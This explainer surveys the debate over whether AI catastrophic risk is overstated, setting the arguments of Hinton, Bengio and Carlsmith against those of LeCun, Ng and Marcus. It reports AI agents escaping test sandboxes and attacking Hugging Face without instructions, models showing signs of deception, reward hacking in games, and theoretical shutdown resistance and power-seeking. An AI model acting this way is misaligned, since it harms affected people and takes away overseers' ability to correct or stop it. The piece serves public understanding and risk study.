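# Are AI Risks Overstated? The Dispute over Catastrophe, Job Loss and Regulation

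## What the dispute is about

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how dangerous their field is. Some of its most honoured scientists warn that AI could cause human extinction. Others, just as honoured, think the warnings are wrong, and several think the warnings themselves do harm. There is also a dispute about whether AI will leave large numbers of people without work, and both disputes influence the debate over what governments should do. For years most of the debate took place among specialists, but since September 2026 it has also taken place on television news and in the US Senate.

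### Three questions in one argument

People disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, whether it will destroy jobs on a large scale, and what the law should do. These are separate questions. The worst catastrophe would be an existential one, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its own future. Catastrophic risk is a broader term that also includes lesser disasters, such as an AI-assisted attack that kills very many people. Governments can steer AI by using taxes, public funding, standards or liability to influence which systems companies build and how people use them. They can also restrict it through licences, pauses or bans.

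Public argument tends to combine all of these issues. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks, asked in a single paragraph "Should we automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones?" and whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization". It called on AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. It also called for audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research, which are steering measures. A reader worried only about jobs could not sign the letter without also endorsing the pause.

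A person's answer to one of these questions does not settle their answers to the others. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus signed that letter, as The Decoder reported, and in September 2026 he told his readers that AI would not kill everyone by 2030. Dario Amodei has signed a warning of extinction and runs one of the companies that build the most advanced systems. The questions also differ in the evidence available. Statisticians can count jobs as they disappear, but nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes, so the first question rests on arguments about future systems and inferences from present ones. Two people who agreed on both forecasts could still disagree about the law, because they might differ over whether a given rule would work or how much risk is tolerable.

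### How the systems work, and the terms people use

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most are large language models (LLMs), which developers build in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, they feed enormous quantities of text through a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. The network predicts the next word or word fragment, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. After trillions of predictions, the network can plausibly continue almost any passage, and doing that well requires a good deal of grammar, factual knowledge and something like reasoning. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers. They also give it tasks whose results a computer can check, such as mathematics and coding,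 and reinforce whatever led to success.

Nobody writes an AI model's behaviour line by line, as a programmer would in ordinary software, and engineers find out much of what a model can do by testing it. This is why the pause letter says that not even the creators of these systems can "understand, predict, or reliably control" them.

An AI agent is a model that software has connected to tools so that it can act over many steps. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*, the computer scientist Cal Newport, a critic of the extinction warnings, describes this as a loop. An ordinary program sends the model a description of a goal and the current situation and prompts it for the next action. The program carries out the answer, updates its record of what happened, and repeats the process. Developers can restrict the loop, for instance with a sandbox, a computing environment cut off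 from real systems. Newport writes that the program executes the model's suggestions "blindly", emphasising the software that people chose to build around the model. People who fear agents can accept the same description. They worry, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, that a sufficiently autonomous system could deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist a shutdown.

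Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) describes a small failure of alignment. Developers trained an agent to play a racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming that points meant winning. The agent went in circles collecting points and never finished the race. This failure was harmless, and someone could switch the agent off. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes.

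Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Definitions vary widely, so two forecasts of when it will arrive may be about different things. Brookings cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as a system far better than people at nearly every kind of mental work that matters. The feared route from AGI to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves its own capabilities and the improved version then does the same.

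People in the field express their fears as p(doom), the probability they assign to AI causing an existential catastrophe. The number means little without a specified outcome and time period, and people often leave out one or both. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, specified both when he put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which may or may not mean extinction. Axios reports Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% estimate as the chance of extinction, while *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the same range as the odds of an "AI-driven catastrophe".

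Such figures can be badly misreported. A blogger once listed 10–50% as the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's estimate of existential risk. Bengio wrote in to say that the range was for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands at a workshop.

### How the argument became public

The idea dates back to at least 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "intelligence explosion", but it reached a mass audience only after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. The pause letter followed on 22 March 2023 and has gathered more than 31,000 signatures.

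The Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023 (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The statement is one sentence long: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it together with Hinton and Bengio. It contains no probability, date or policy, which helps explain how company chiefs and their critics could all sign it.

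Three weeks later, at a sold-out hall in Toronto, four researchers debated whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it does, against Yann LeCun, then at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023). Support for the motion fell from 67% to 64%, which Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records as a win for LeCun and Mitchell. The voting system apparently broke down at the end and the organisers collected votes by email, as von Wendt (2023) explains in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. Nobody outside the organisation knows how many people replied, so the result is weak evidence of persuasion.

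Von Wendt, who admits to a heavy bias towards Bengio's side, also noticed that the two winners disagreed with each other. LeCun thought superhuman AI was possible and expected people to keep it under control, while Mitchell did not expect it in the foreseeable future.

That autumn the argument turned to motives. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, said that big technology companies were "lying" about some risks to bring on strict regulation and shut down competition. LeCun, however, thought that some technology leaders were sincerely worried but wrong, VentureBeat reported.

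The next major round of the dispute began on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in a series of posts on X. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that his case was narrower than that line suggests. He said the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure on it, not that it was fake. He also said that researchers who saw the hazards carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone. He wanted a coordinated slowdown, perhaps with a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

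Hubinger replied the next day that Coxon was right, gave his own figure, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. He also said that today's models are low risk, The Rundown AI reported. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had long expected AI to advance gradually and safely, now saw "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

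Coxon's posts drew more than 100 million views within days, whereas a very similar resignation message from OpenAI's Jan Leike in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent on the left, proposed a ban on superintelligence. Lichtenberg doubts that the argument had improved. Americans had already turned against data centres in the preceding months, and OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed in the summer that their models had got out of test environments. Lichtenberg also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which a belief comes to seem more plausible because people keep encountering it. A cascade can spread a true warning as readily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against the warning.

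Many took the episode for marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from a planned share sale. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview by Cerf (2026), the machine-learning pioneer said that young people who resign like this claim to give up money but already have their stock options. That looks mistaken for Coxon's Anthropic equity, since Coxon told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of it would have vested. His statement does not cover whatever he earned at OpenAI.

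### The main figures

- Geoffrey Hinton is an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto. He left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks.
- Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, founded the Mila research institute and, in 2025, the non-profit safety laboratory LawZero. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and LeCun.
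- Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is executive chairman of AMI Labs. The company has raised over $1 billion to develop an alternative to language models, which LeCun regards as a dead end, according to Brown University (2026).
- Andrew Ng founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI and AI Fund, which builds and backs AI start-ups. Strict rules could raise costs for those businesses.
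- Stuart Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the standard AI textbook and signed both of the 2023 texts.
- Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, has founded two AI companies, and sold one of them to Uber. He now writes a newsletter critical of the industry.
- Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, and Sayash Kapoor, who did his doctoral research with him there, wrote the book *AI Snake Oil* and the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, in which they expect AI to change society over decades.
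- Dario Amodei co-founded Anthropic and is its chief executive. He has the largest direct stake of anyone here: Axios reported in September 2026 that the share sale could value the company at $2 trillion.

LeCun advises ignoring the chief executives, because they stand to gain when their products sound powerful. He also has an interest, since AMI Labs gains if investors lose faith in language models. Such interests are a reason to check a claim, but they do not show whether it is true.

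### Four meanings of "overstated"

Some critics argue that people overestimate the probability of catastrophe. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. According to von Wendt's summary of the Toronto debate, LeCun had compared the danger there to that of an asteroid strike.

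Another complaint is that the predicted date is too early. When Coxon said on television that the human species might not be here in five years, Marcus (2026) replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that nobody needs to worry about that scenario. Ruling out extinction by 2030 does not rule it out by 2060, so someone could accept Marcus's point and still want governments to start preparing.

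Others object to how the risks are ranked. Mills (2026) reports that the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick says talk of doom is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats. The Brookings commentary of July 2025 held that society must eventually face existential risk but that more urgent harms came first, partly because AI agents were then nowhere near doing AI research. By September 2026 Axios was describing "breathtaking leaps" in AI's ability to speed up AI research, so anyone who still ranks the risks this way needs another reason.

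Finally, the warnings themselves may do harm. LeCun says that a small proportion of high-school students are depressed because they have read that AI will cause human extinction, though Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) gives no figures to support this. Ng fears that exaggerated risks will help lobbyists win rules that suppress open-source AI, meaning models that anyone may download and adapt. But a true warning can also frighten teenagers or lead to a bad law. In September 2026, according to Constantin's *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (2026), Ng again called the warnings science fiction and a public-relations wave meant to shape regulation. The second claim is about motive, and proving it would not show how large the risk is.

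## The case that catastrophic risk is serious

The case for worrying about catastrophe usually has five steps. Companies will build AI systems more capable than people. Training will not reliably give those systems the goals their developers intend. Whatever its goals, such a system will often achieve more of them by gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. Competition will push companies to release systems before anyone can show that they are safe. If people lose control of these systems, they may never regain it.

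Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) sets out a stricter version of the argument, with six premises about what will happen by 2070. It concerns systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems, which need not be conscious or malicious, also make and carry out plans and have a fairly accurate model of what they could gain from power over people.

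### Systems more capable than people

Carlsmith supports the first step by arguing that the human brain is nowhere near a physical limit. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, and a modern computer's clock runs about ten million times faster. A brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, while a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. This suggests that machines could surpass people at some point, but it doesn't show when.

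*The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) defines "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. In January, Amodei thought such a system might be only one or two years away, or considerably further. His main evidence is that AI systems have improved predictably as developers added computing power and training tasks. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he says this trend has held for a decade but is not certain to continue. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI.

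Plenty of critics accept this first step. LeCun thinks superhuman AI is possible, and his quarrel is with what is supposed to follow.

### Goals that nobody intended

Developers can only reward behaviour and hope the system learns the right goal, which can go wrong in two ways. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) collects examples of both, although Thorstad criticises the argument.

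Reward mis-specification occurs when developers reward a stand-in for what they want, as with the agent in the racing game. Researchers rewarded one simulated agent for seeing fewer dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. In 2019, Stuart Russell gave an extreme hypothetical in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as fast as possible, and within weeks it induces tumours in every living person because that is the quickest way to run the trials.

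In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is right but the system learns a different goal that earns the same reward during training. One agent learned to open chests with keys. When researchers moved it to a setting with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests.

Developers might also fail to notice a bad goal. They understand little of what happens inside a large model, and a system that planned to act against them would have reason to hide its plans. In *The ball is in policymakers' hands* (2026), Bengio told Transformer that several such concerns had been only theoretical until that year, and that some frontier models now showed early signs of deception. Samuel Marks, who leads a model oversight team at Anthropic, wrote that nobody can yet align these systems reliably and that existing techniques only "nudge AIs towards better behavior". Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns,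 warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports his remarks and Hubinger's statement that Anthropic is not clearly on track to find a way to align superintelligence.

Thorstad thinks these examples prove much less than people think, because most involve very simple systems, whereas a language model understands what people mean. He told GPT-4o, by then an old model, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

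Hinton concedes part of this. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports his example of people asking an AI to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. He says a moderately intelligent system might conclude that it should get rid of people, whereas a really smart one would realise that nobody wanted that. But a system could know what people want without caring about it. *Munk AI debate*, a blog post about the Toronto event, illustrates this with sociopaths, who can understand moral rules perfectly well without feeling moved by them.

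Thorstad's test therefore counts against Russell's idea of a literal-minded machine, but it is weak evidence about how a system would act if it had real power. There is also no published example of misgeneralisation close to the scale that the argument for catastrophe depends on.

### Instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the idea that some means are useful for almost any end. An agent that manages a supply chain and an agent that proves theorems have different goals, but both can do more with extra computing power, and neither can finish its work if someone switches it off. Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals because these would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals.

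In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove something like this mathematically. They treated power as the ability to reach valuable states in the future. In a simplified case, an agent can go left, where it shuts down and only one outcome is possible, or right, where it stays on and can choose among three outcomes. If the four outcomes are given random values, each is equally likely to be the best, so an agent that wants the best outcome will stay on three times out of four. With 99 outcomes on the right, it would stay on 99 times out of 100.

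However, developers do not pick goals at random, and they can retrain or discard systems that behave badly in tests, so the share of possible goals that favour staying on is not the same as the probability that a real system will resist shutdown.

Thorstad disputes the inference marked by "and so" in Bostrom's statement. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. For a catastrophe, an AI would have to want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that it would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Thorstad finds that neither the informal arguments nor Turner's theorem establishes that an AI would be like this. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly concludes that the narrower claim that AI will resist shutdown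 needs substantial extra assumptions. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) cites the further complication that agents with different goals may also choose different means.

In a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion *On the Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei objects to a hidden assumption in the simple version of the argument, that models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". He says this does not match what has happened in practice.

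None of these objections shows that AI will not seek power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) fairly says that critics have found a lack of support for the general claim that it will, and that nobody yet has a satisfactory proof of it. It is more defensible to claim that a system is likely to seek power if it plans far enough ahead to use that power, cares a lot about its objective and little about human wishes, and has a good chance of succeeding. Hinton has a similar fear. He told the *Atlantic* that an AI much smarter than people would often take control "because that's the way to get stuff done". Bengio had warned a year earlier of machines with "preservation goals" of their own, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*.

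### The race, and why the loss might be permanent

Those who worry about catastrophe expect that companies won't wait for alignment to be solved. Nolan reports that Coxon described his colleagues at Anthropic as "locked in a race to get there first" because they expect any rival to be less responsible. Marks gave a similar explanation. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, argues in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition makes every frontier company underinvest in safety because falling behind is too damaging. Anthropic has also removed a pledge to halt development if it fails to control the risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

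This is probably the best supported of the five steps. The witnesses have worked inside the companies, and Amodei, who has strong reasons to deny it, also warns of a race to the bottom. But governments or the companies themselves can change the incentives that drive the race. By September Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down.

The last step is about recovery. Carlsmith explains why AI might be different from other technologies, where people usually learn from a disaster and build the next plane or reactor better. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but a capable AI system that seeks power would also be trying to spread and to defeat the people cleaning it up. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects people to "permanently lose control" of a superintelligence unless alignment methods improve first, Axios reported.

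A costly accident is very different from a permanent loss of control. After a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face without instructions in July, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be terrible, but humanity would survive it and could respond. Carlsmith separates the premise that AI systems seek power in ways that do over a trillion dollars of damage from the next premise, that this grows until it disempowers more or less everyone, so someone can believe the first and doubt the second.

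### Disasters that need no rogue AI

Some of the feared disasters involve AI that does exactly what its user wants. According to Quartz's summary, Amodei's January essay covers misuse by individuals, particularly in biology, and by states. A model that can guide a novice through work that once required a trained virologist would greatly increase the number of people able to start an epidemic. Aligning the model more closely with its user would not prevent this, because the user intends the harm. Protection depends on the developer's safeguards and on whether other developers have them too.

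States and companies could misuse AI on a larger scale. A dictator today needs soldiers, police and clerks, some of whom may refuse orders. If AI did their work, that check would weaken, and AI surveillance could help a regime find its opponents before they organise. Amodei fears this could end in a global totalitarian state.

An engineered epidemic would be a catastrophe, though humanity would probably recover. A dictatorship that nobody could overthrow might kill far fewer people and still be an existential catastrophe, because it would permanently end most people's say over the future.

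### Multiplying the premises

Two people who differ moderately over each of the main argument's five steps can assign its conclusion probabilities a factor of ten apart. If the steps are independent and each has a probability of 0.8, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If each has a probability of 0.5, the chance is about 3%.

The obvious objection is that long chains of reasoning mislead. Each step sounds plausible, so people believe the whole argument, even though it cannot be more likely to be true than its least likely step. No one has measured the probabilities of the steps either. Carlsmith cautions that his are subjective and that the claims they apply to are imprecise. His first estimate was about 5% by 2070, which he called "highly-unstable", and a year later he had raised it to more than 10%.

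Defenders reply that the steps are not independent. For example, there might be an even chance that AI is fundamentally hard to control. If it is, each of the five steps has a probability of 0.9, and if it isn't, each has a probability of 0.1. Averaged over both cases, every step still has a probability of 0.5, but the chance that all five are true is now about 30%, because in the bad case they tend to come true together. Carlsmith therefore asks how likely each premise is given the ones before it. Anyone who instead cautiously marks every step down to a half will get a number that is too low.

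Dependence between the steps can also reduce the risk. For example, if AI systems start to misbehave in public, companies and governments may become more careful, which would make a later step less likely.

Defenders add that disaster could come by several routes. Three independent routes with a 3% chance each would give a combined chance of almost 9%. Carlsmith's figure covers only one route, so it is not an estimate of all existential risk from AI.

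### How worried the worried are

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip-maker Nvidia, complained in September 2026 that Hinton's estimate had no basis in science or research. Hinton replied that he was not making a prediction and wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026). A month earlier he had told the BBC that nobody knows how to work out a proper estimate, but that 10% did not seem unreasonable and 1% would be silly, as 凤凰网 reported in *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026). If nobody knows how to estimate the risk, it is hard to see how he can rule out 1%, so these numbers are best read as showing how worried a person is.

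| Person | Date of statement | Stated chance | Outcome and period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph Carlsmith | April 2021; May 2022 | About 5%; over 10% | Existential catastrophe by 2070, through power-seeking AI only | Carlsmith |
| Geoffrey Hinton | October 2026 | 10–20% | Human extinction in the coming decades | 凤凰网 |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | Over 10% | Human extinction within ten years | Nolan |
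| Dario Amodei | 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly"; no period | Axios |
| Elon Musk | Before September 2026 | Up to 20% | Neither outcome nor period specified | Axios |

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, are far more pessimistic than anyone in the table. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods will kill everyone. They are close to certain of this, but they would not expect the disaster if governments prevented anyone from building such a system.

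Amodei rejects that kind of certainty. In a January essay he criticised "doomerism", meaning the belief that doom is inevitable and, more broadly, a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he also rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, because the odds depend on how carefully people build and govern it. This view allows him to build AI while warning about it. If careful developers stayed out, he argues, the world would lose cures for diseases or leave the technology to authoritarian states. In *On The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), a reply to the January essay, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the essay's account of the "doomers" false. He also objected that Amodei deals only with AI at roughly the level of human geniuses, as if progress would then mostly stop.

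Bengio has become more hopeful about the technical problem and less patient with the companies. In January, Fortune (2026) described the core of his proposed solution as a model with no agenda that only makes honest predictions about how the world works and could check the plans of more powerful agents. Bengio told the UN Security Council on 23 September that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but offer no convincing technical solutions.

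On 8 October Bengio went further in an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), addressed to the researchers he trained and those who trained on his work. He admits that he spent years playing down the danger because he loved his research, and he acknowledges good reasons to stay, since insiders have far more information and resources than outsiders. But he argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the argument that each company must win because its rivals are worse. He also asks people to join efforts like his own laboratory, LawZero, to which he says Canada and Germany have just committed more than $200 million.

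The drawback of his advice is that if the most cautious people leave, less cautious people will make the decisions. Whether leaving is worse than staying depends on how much influence safety staff really have, and those who have left and those who have stayed disagree about this.

### Why a small probability might be enough

Hinton compares the risk to a car with a 10% chance of rolling over, which you would not get into if you knew the odds. The comparison is persuasive at 10%, but some people would demand strong precautions even at 1% or less because of the expected loss. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives. A measure that cut the risk from 1% to 0.9% would save eight million lives in expectation, which would justify a very large expense. The expected loss is much larger for those who also count the people who would otherwise live in future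 centuries.

Bengio's letter goes further. Its passage on the speeches that he, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman gave at the UN includes the line "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable". Taken literally, that would rule out almost any powerful technology, and it gives no weight to the diseases that AI might cure. The calculation of expected loss does allow for such benefits, but it supports only precautions that lower the risk. It would not support a rule that merely moved the work to a more careless developer.

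Critics often answer that there is no tested model for calculating the probability of extinction. The post *Munk AI debate* replies with a thought experiment. If astronomers saw a fleet of alien spaceships approaching the Earth, nobody could calculate the chance that the aliens would wipe humanity out, but it would still be absurd to call it negligible. The analogy assumes that something like the fleet is already in view, which many critics deny. The post puts the chance of extinction from AI at more than 10% within 50 years. Its author nonetheless weakly opposed the ban on large training runs that others were proposing at the time.

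## The case that catastrophic risk is overstated

In *Learning Abstractions*, Yann LeCun tells the Google executive James Manyika that he has no doubt machines will one day match people in every domain, but he denies that any catastrophic threat is in sight (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). He thinks most of the industry is taking the wrong approach to building such machines, and that engineers will have time to make them safe. Andrew Ng and Gary Marcus also think the warnings are exaggerated, for partly different reasons.

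### What language models lack

LeCun argues that a language model can give a probability to every possible next word because the number of words is finite. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video, which contains countless unpredictable details. He therefore wants systems that first learn a simplified description of the world and make their predictions in those terms, much as physicists predict the pressure of a gas without tracking individual molecules.

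Such a system would have what he calls a world model, which predicts how a given action would change the state of the world. The system could then compare the likely results of several actions before taking any of them. A pure language model has no such step and produces one word after another. Developers can train it on experts' answers to common questions, but there are always unusual questions they did not cover, and when asked one, a system that seemed brilliant "suddenly looks totally stupid".

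Yann LeCun considers current AI systems "completely helpless" in the physical world, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He said that, at best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence. In Seoul on 12 October, he pointed out that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams, while robots struggle with household chores that a ten-year-old can do without training (金融界, *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制*, 2026). He told Axios in May that AI researchers have a long history of expecting human-level machines too soon.

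LeCun's argument rests on a present limitation that future systems may not share, and his own company exists to remove it. If the company succeeds, the argument will no longer hold. The argument also applies only to pure language models. LeCun concedes that some current systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to choose the best, which he calls a very primitive form of search. Companies can keep adding parts like these. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* quotes him as saying at the VivaTech conference that "there is simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through language models. He may be right about that, but it would not show how far a hybrid system could go.

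An AI system could also do great harm without understanding kitchens, by using only text and code to break into computers, manipulate people or speed up AI research. In May LeCun told Axios that AI was "still not very good at reasoning". By October he was saying it merely reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software development, according to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). Software development is a large exception, because it is the skill AI most needs to help build better AI.

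A poor grasp of the physical world can also be a hazard. LeCun said at Brown that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and that acting without this ability "might be dangerous". So although his argument is good evidence against a takeover in the next few years, it is only weak evidence against serious accidents.

### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

In 2023 LeCun called the idea of an AI takeover "a projection of human nature on machines", as TechSpot reported. He argues that some people want to dominate others because humans evolved as a social species with a hierarchy. Orangutans are also clever, but they live mostly alone and show no such drive. LeCun told Manyika that "we will still be their boss" when machines are highly intelligent. He compares this to political leaders, who often employ people more intelligent than themselves, most of whom don't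 want the leader's job.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that intelligence alone produces ambition, but instrumental convergence requires only a goal that power would help to achieve. LeCun and Stuart Russell debated this publicly in 2019. Russell described a simple mathematical model in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, but the robot can press a button that disables the person first. The robot's best strategy in this model is to press the button, however unlikely the person is to interfere.

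LeCun replied that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a powerful machine such an objective without safeguards, which he compared to building a car without brakes. If a safeguard failed, he argued, engineers could change the objective, as Facebook had done when it stopped maximising clicks. Russell thought developers give machines badly chosen objectives all the time, and he also used maximising clicks as an example.

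Facebook's experience supports both LeCun and Russell. The company corrected its objective, but only after using the bad one on a very large number of people. LeCun's method works if people can still make the correction after something has gone wrong, and he and Russell disagree about whether they could.

The machines LeCun wants to build make this more pressing, because a system that models the world and searches for actions leading to a target state is much closer to Russell's coffee robot than a chatbot is. LeCun would build guardrails into the system's objectives. In a talk that Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes, he says such systems would be safe by design, whereas developers try to make language models safe by fine-tuning them. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* summarises his view that a properly engineered system would be extremely unlikely to cause major harm. The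 design might well be safer than today's, but someone would still have to specify guardrails that rule out every dangerous action, including those nobody has thought of. LeCun has yet to demonstrate this in a system powerful enough to be a real test.

### Gradual progress and the jet aircraft

LeCun said in Seoul that AI improves gradually and in many fields, so a superhuman AI cannot suddenly appear and rule humanity. Gradual progress would let people notice failures and fix them while the systems were still weak.

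Yann LeCun's favourite comparison is with aviation. Business Process Incubator's *Yann LeCun* reproduces a passage in which he imagines someone in 1925 urgently demanding a way to control aircraft that carry hundreds of passengers across oceans at nearly the speed of sound. He argues that it would have been hard to make such aircraft safe before anyone had invented the turbojet. People can now fly halfway around the world safely on two engines, which he says took decades of careful engineering and no "magical recipe for safety". He said in Seoul that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets.

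LeCun complained in 2023 that restricting AI would be like regulating jet airlines before their invention, Gizmodo reported. He is right that it's hard to design safeguards for a machine nobody has designed. But engineers did not make flying safe on their own, and in a sense governments did regulate jet airlines before they were invented. A 1926 law made airworthiness certification compulsory in the United States, 13 years before the first jet flew. When jet airliners arrived, governments could already keep an unsafe design on the ground. They had begun with the propeller aircraft already flying, and the equivalent today would be rules for existing frontier models. Geoffrey Hinton wants independent approval of AI systems on the model of the US drug regulator, according to *'AI 대부' 제프리 힌턴 "AI, 개발하지 않았더라면 인류에게 더 나았을지도"* (진, 2026).

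Aviation also became safer because people studied crashes. Two Comets, the first model of jet airliner, broke up in the air in 1954. Investigators traced the cause to metal fatigue, and manufacturers changed how they built aircraft. LeCun made a similar point at VivaTech, saying that email had brought spam and scams and that people had dealt with them. In both cases, the failures left nearly everyone alive and able to fix the problem. Neither comparison covers the failure Joseph Carlsmith worries about, in which the AI system itself works against efforts to fix it.

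Gradual progress in AI could also be too fast for the people who write safety standards to keep up, especially if AI is helping to build its successors. Not everyone who fears a loss of control expects a sudden leap. Yoshua Bengio told the news agency AFP in September that humanity was already "losing control", and he named autonomous agents as the central threat, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

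LeCun also likens people who would restrict language models to the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire resisting the printing press, because he sees these models as a means of spreading knowledge. The comparison is fair for a chatbot that answers questions, but language models can also break into a company's computers, which a printed book cannot do.

### Badly built test environments

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July did not change LeCun's mind. He told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about it and similar incidents, which he called "totally preventable". He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". Michael I. Jordan likewise told Cerf that chemical engineers would never allow explosions just to see how badly things could go wrong, and that OpenAI had run "rather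 stupid experiments" that encouraged the agents' behaviour.

If better containment would have stopped the attack, nobody needs to suppose that the agents hated people or wanted freedom, which is a useful correction to talk of machines rebelling. But the people who worry about loss of control mostly don't suppose that either. They expect a system to pursue its task in a way nobody intended. Agents that attacked another company while only doing their task would be an example.

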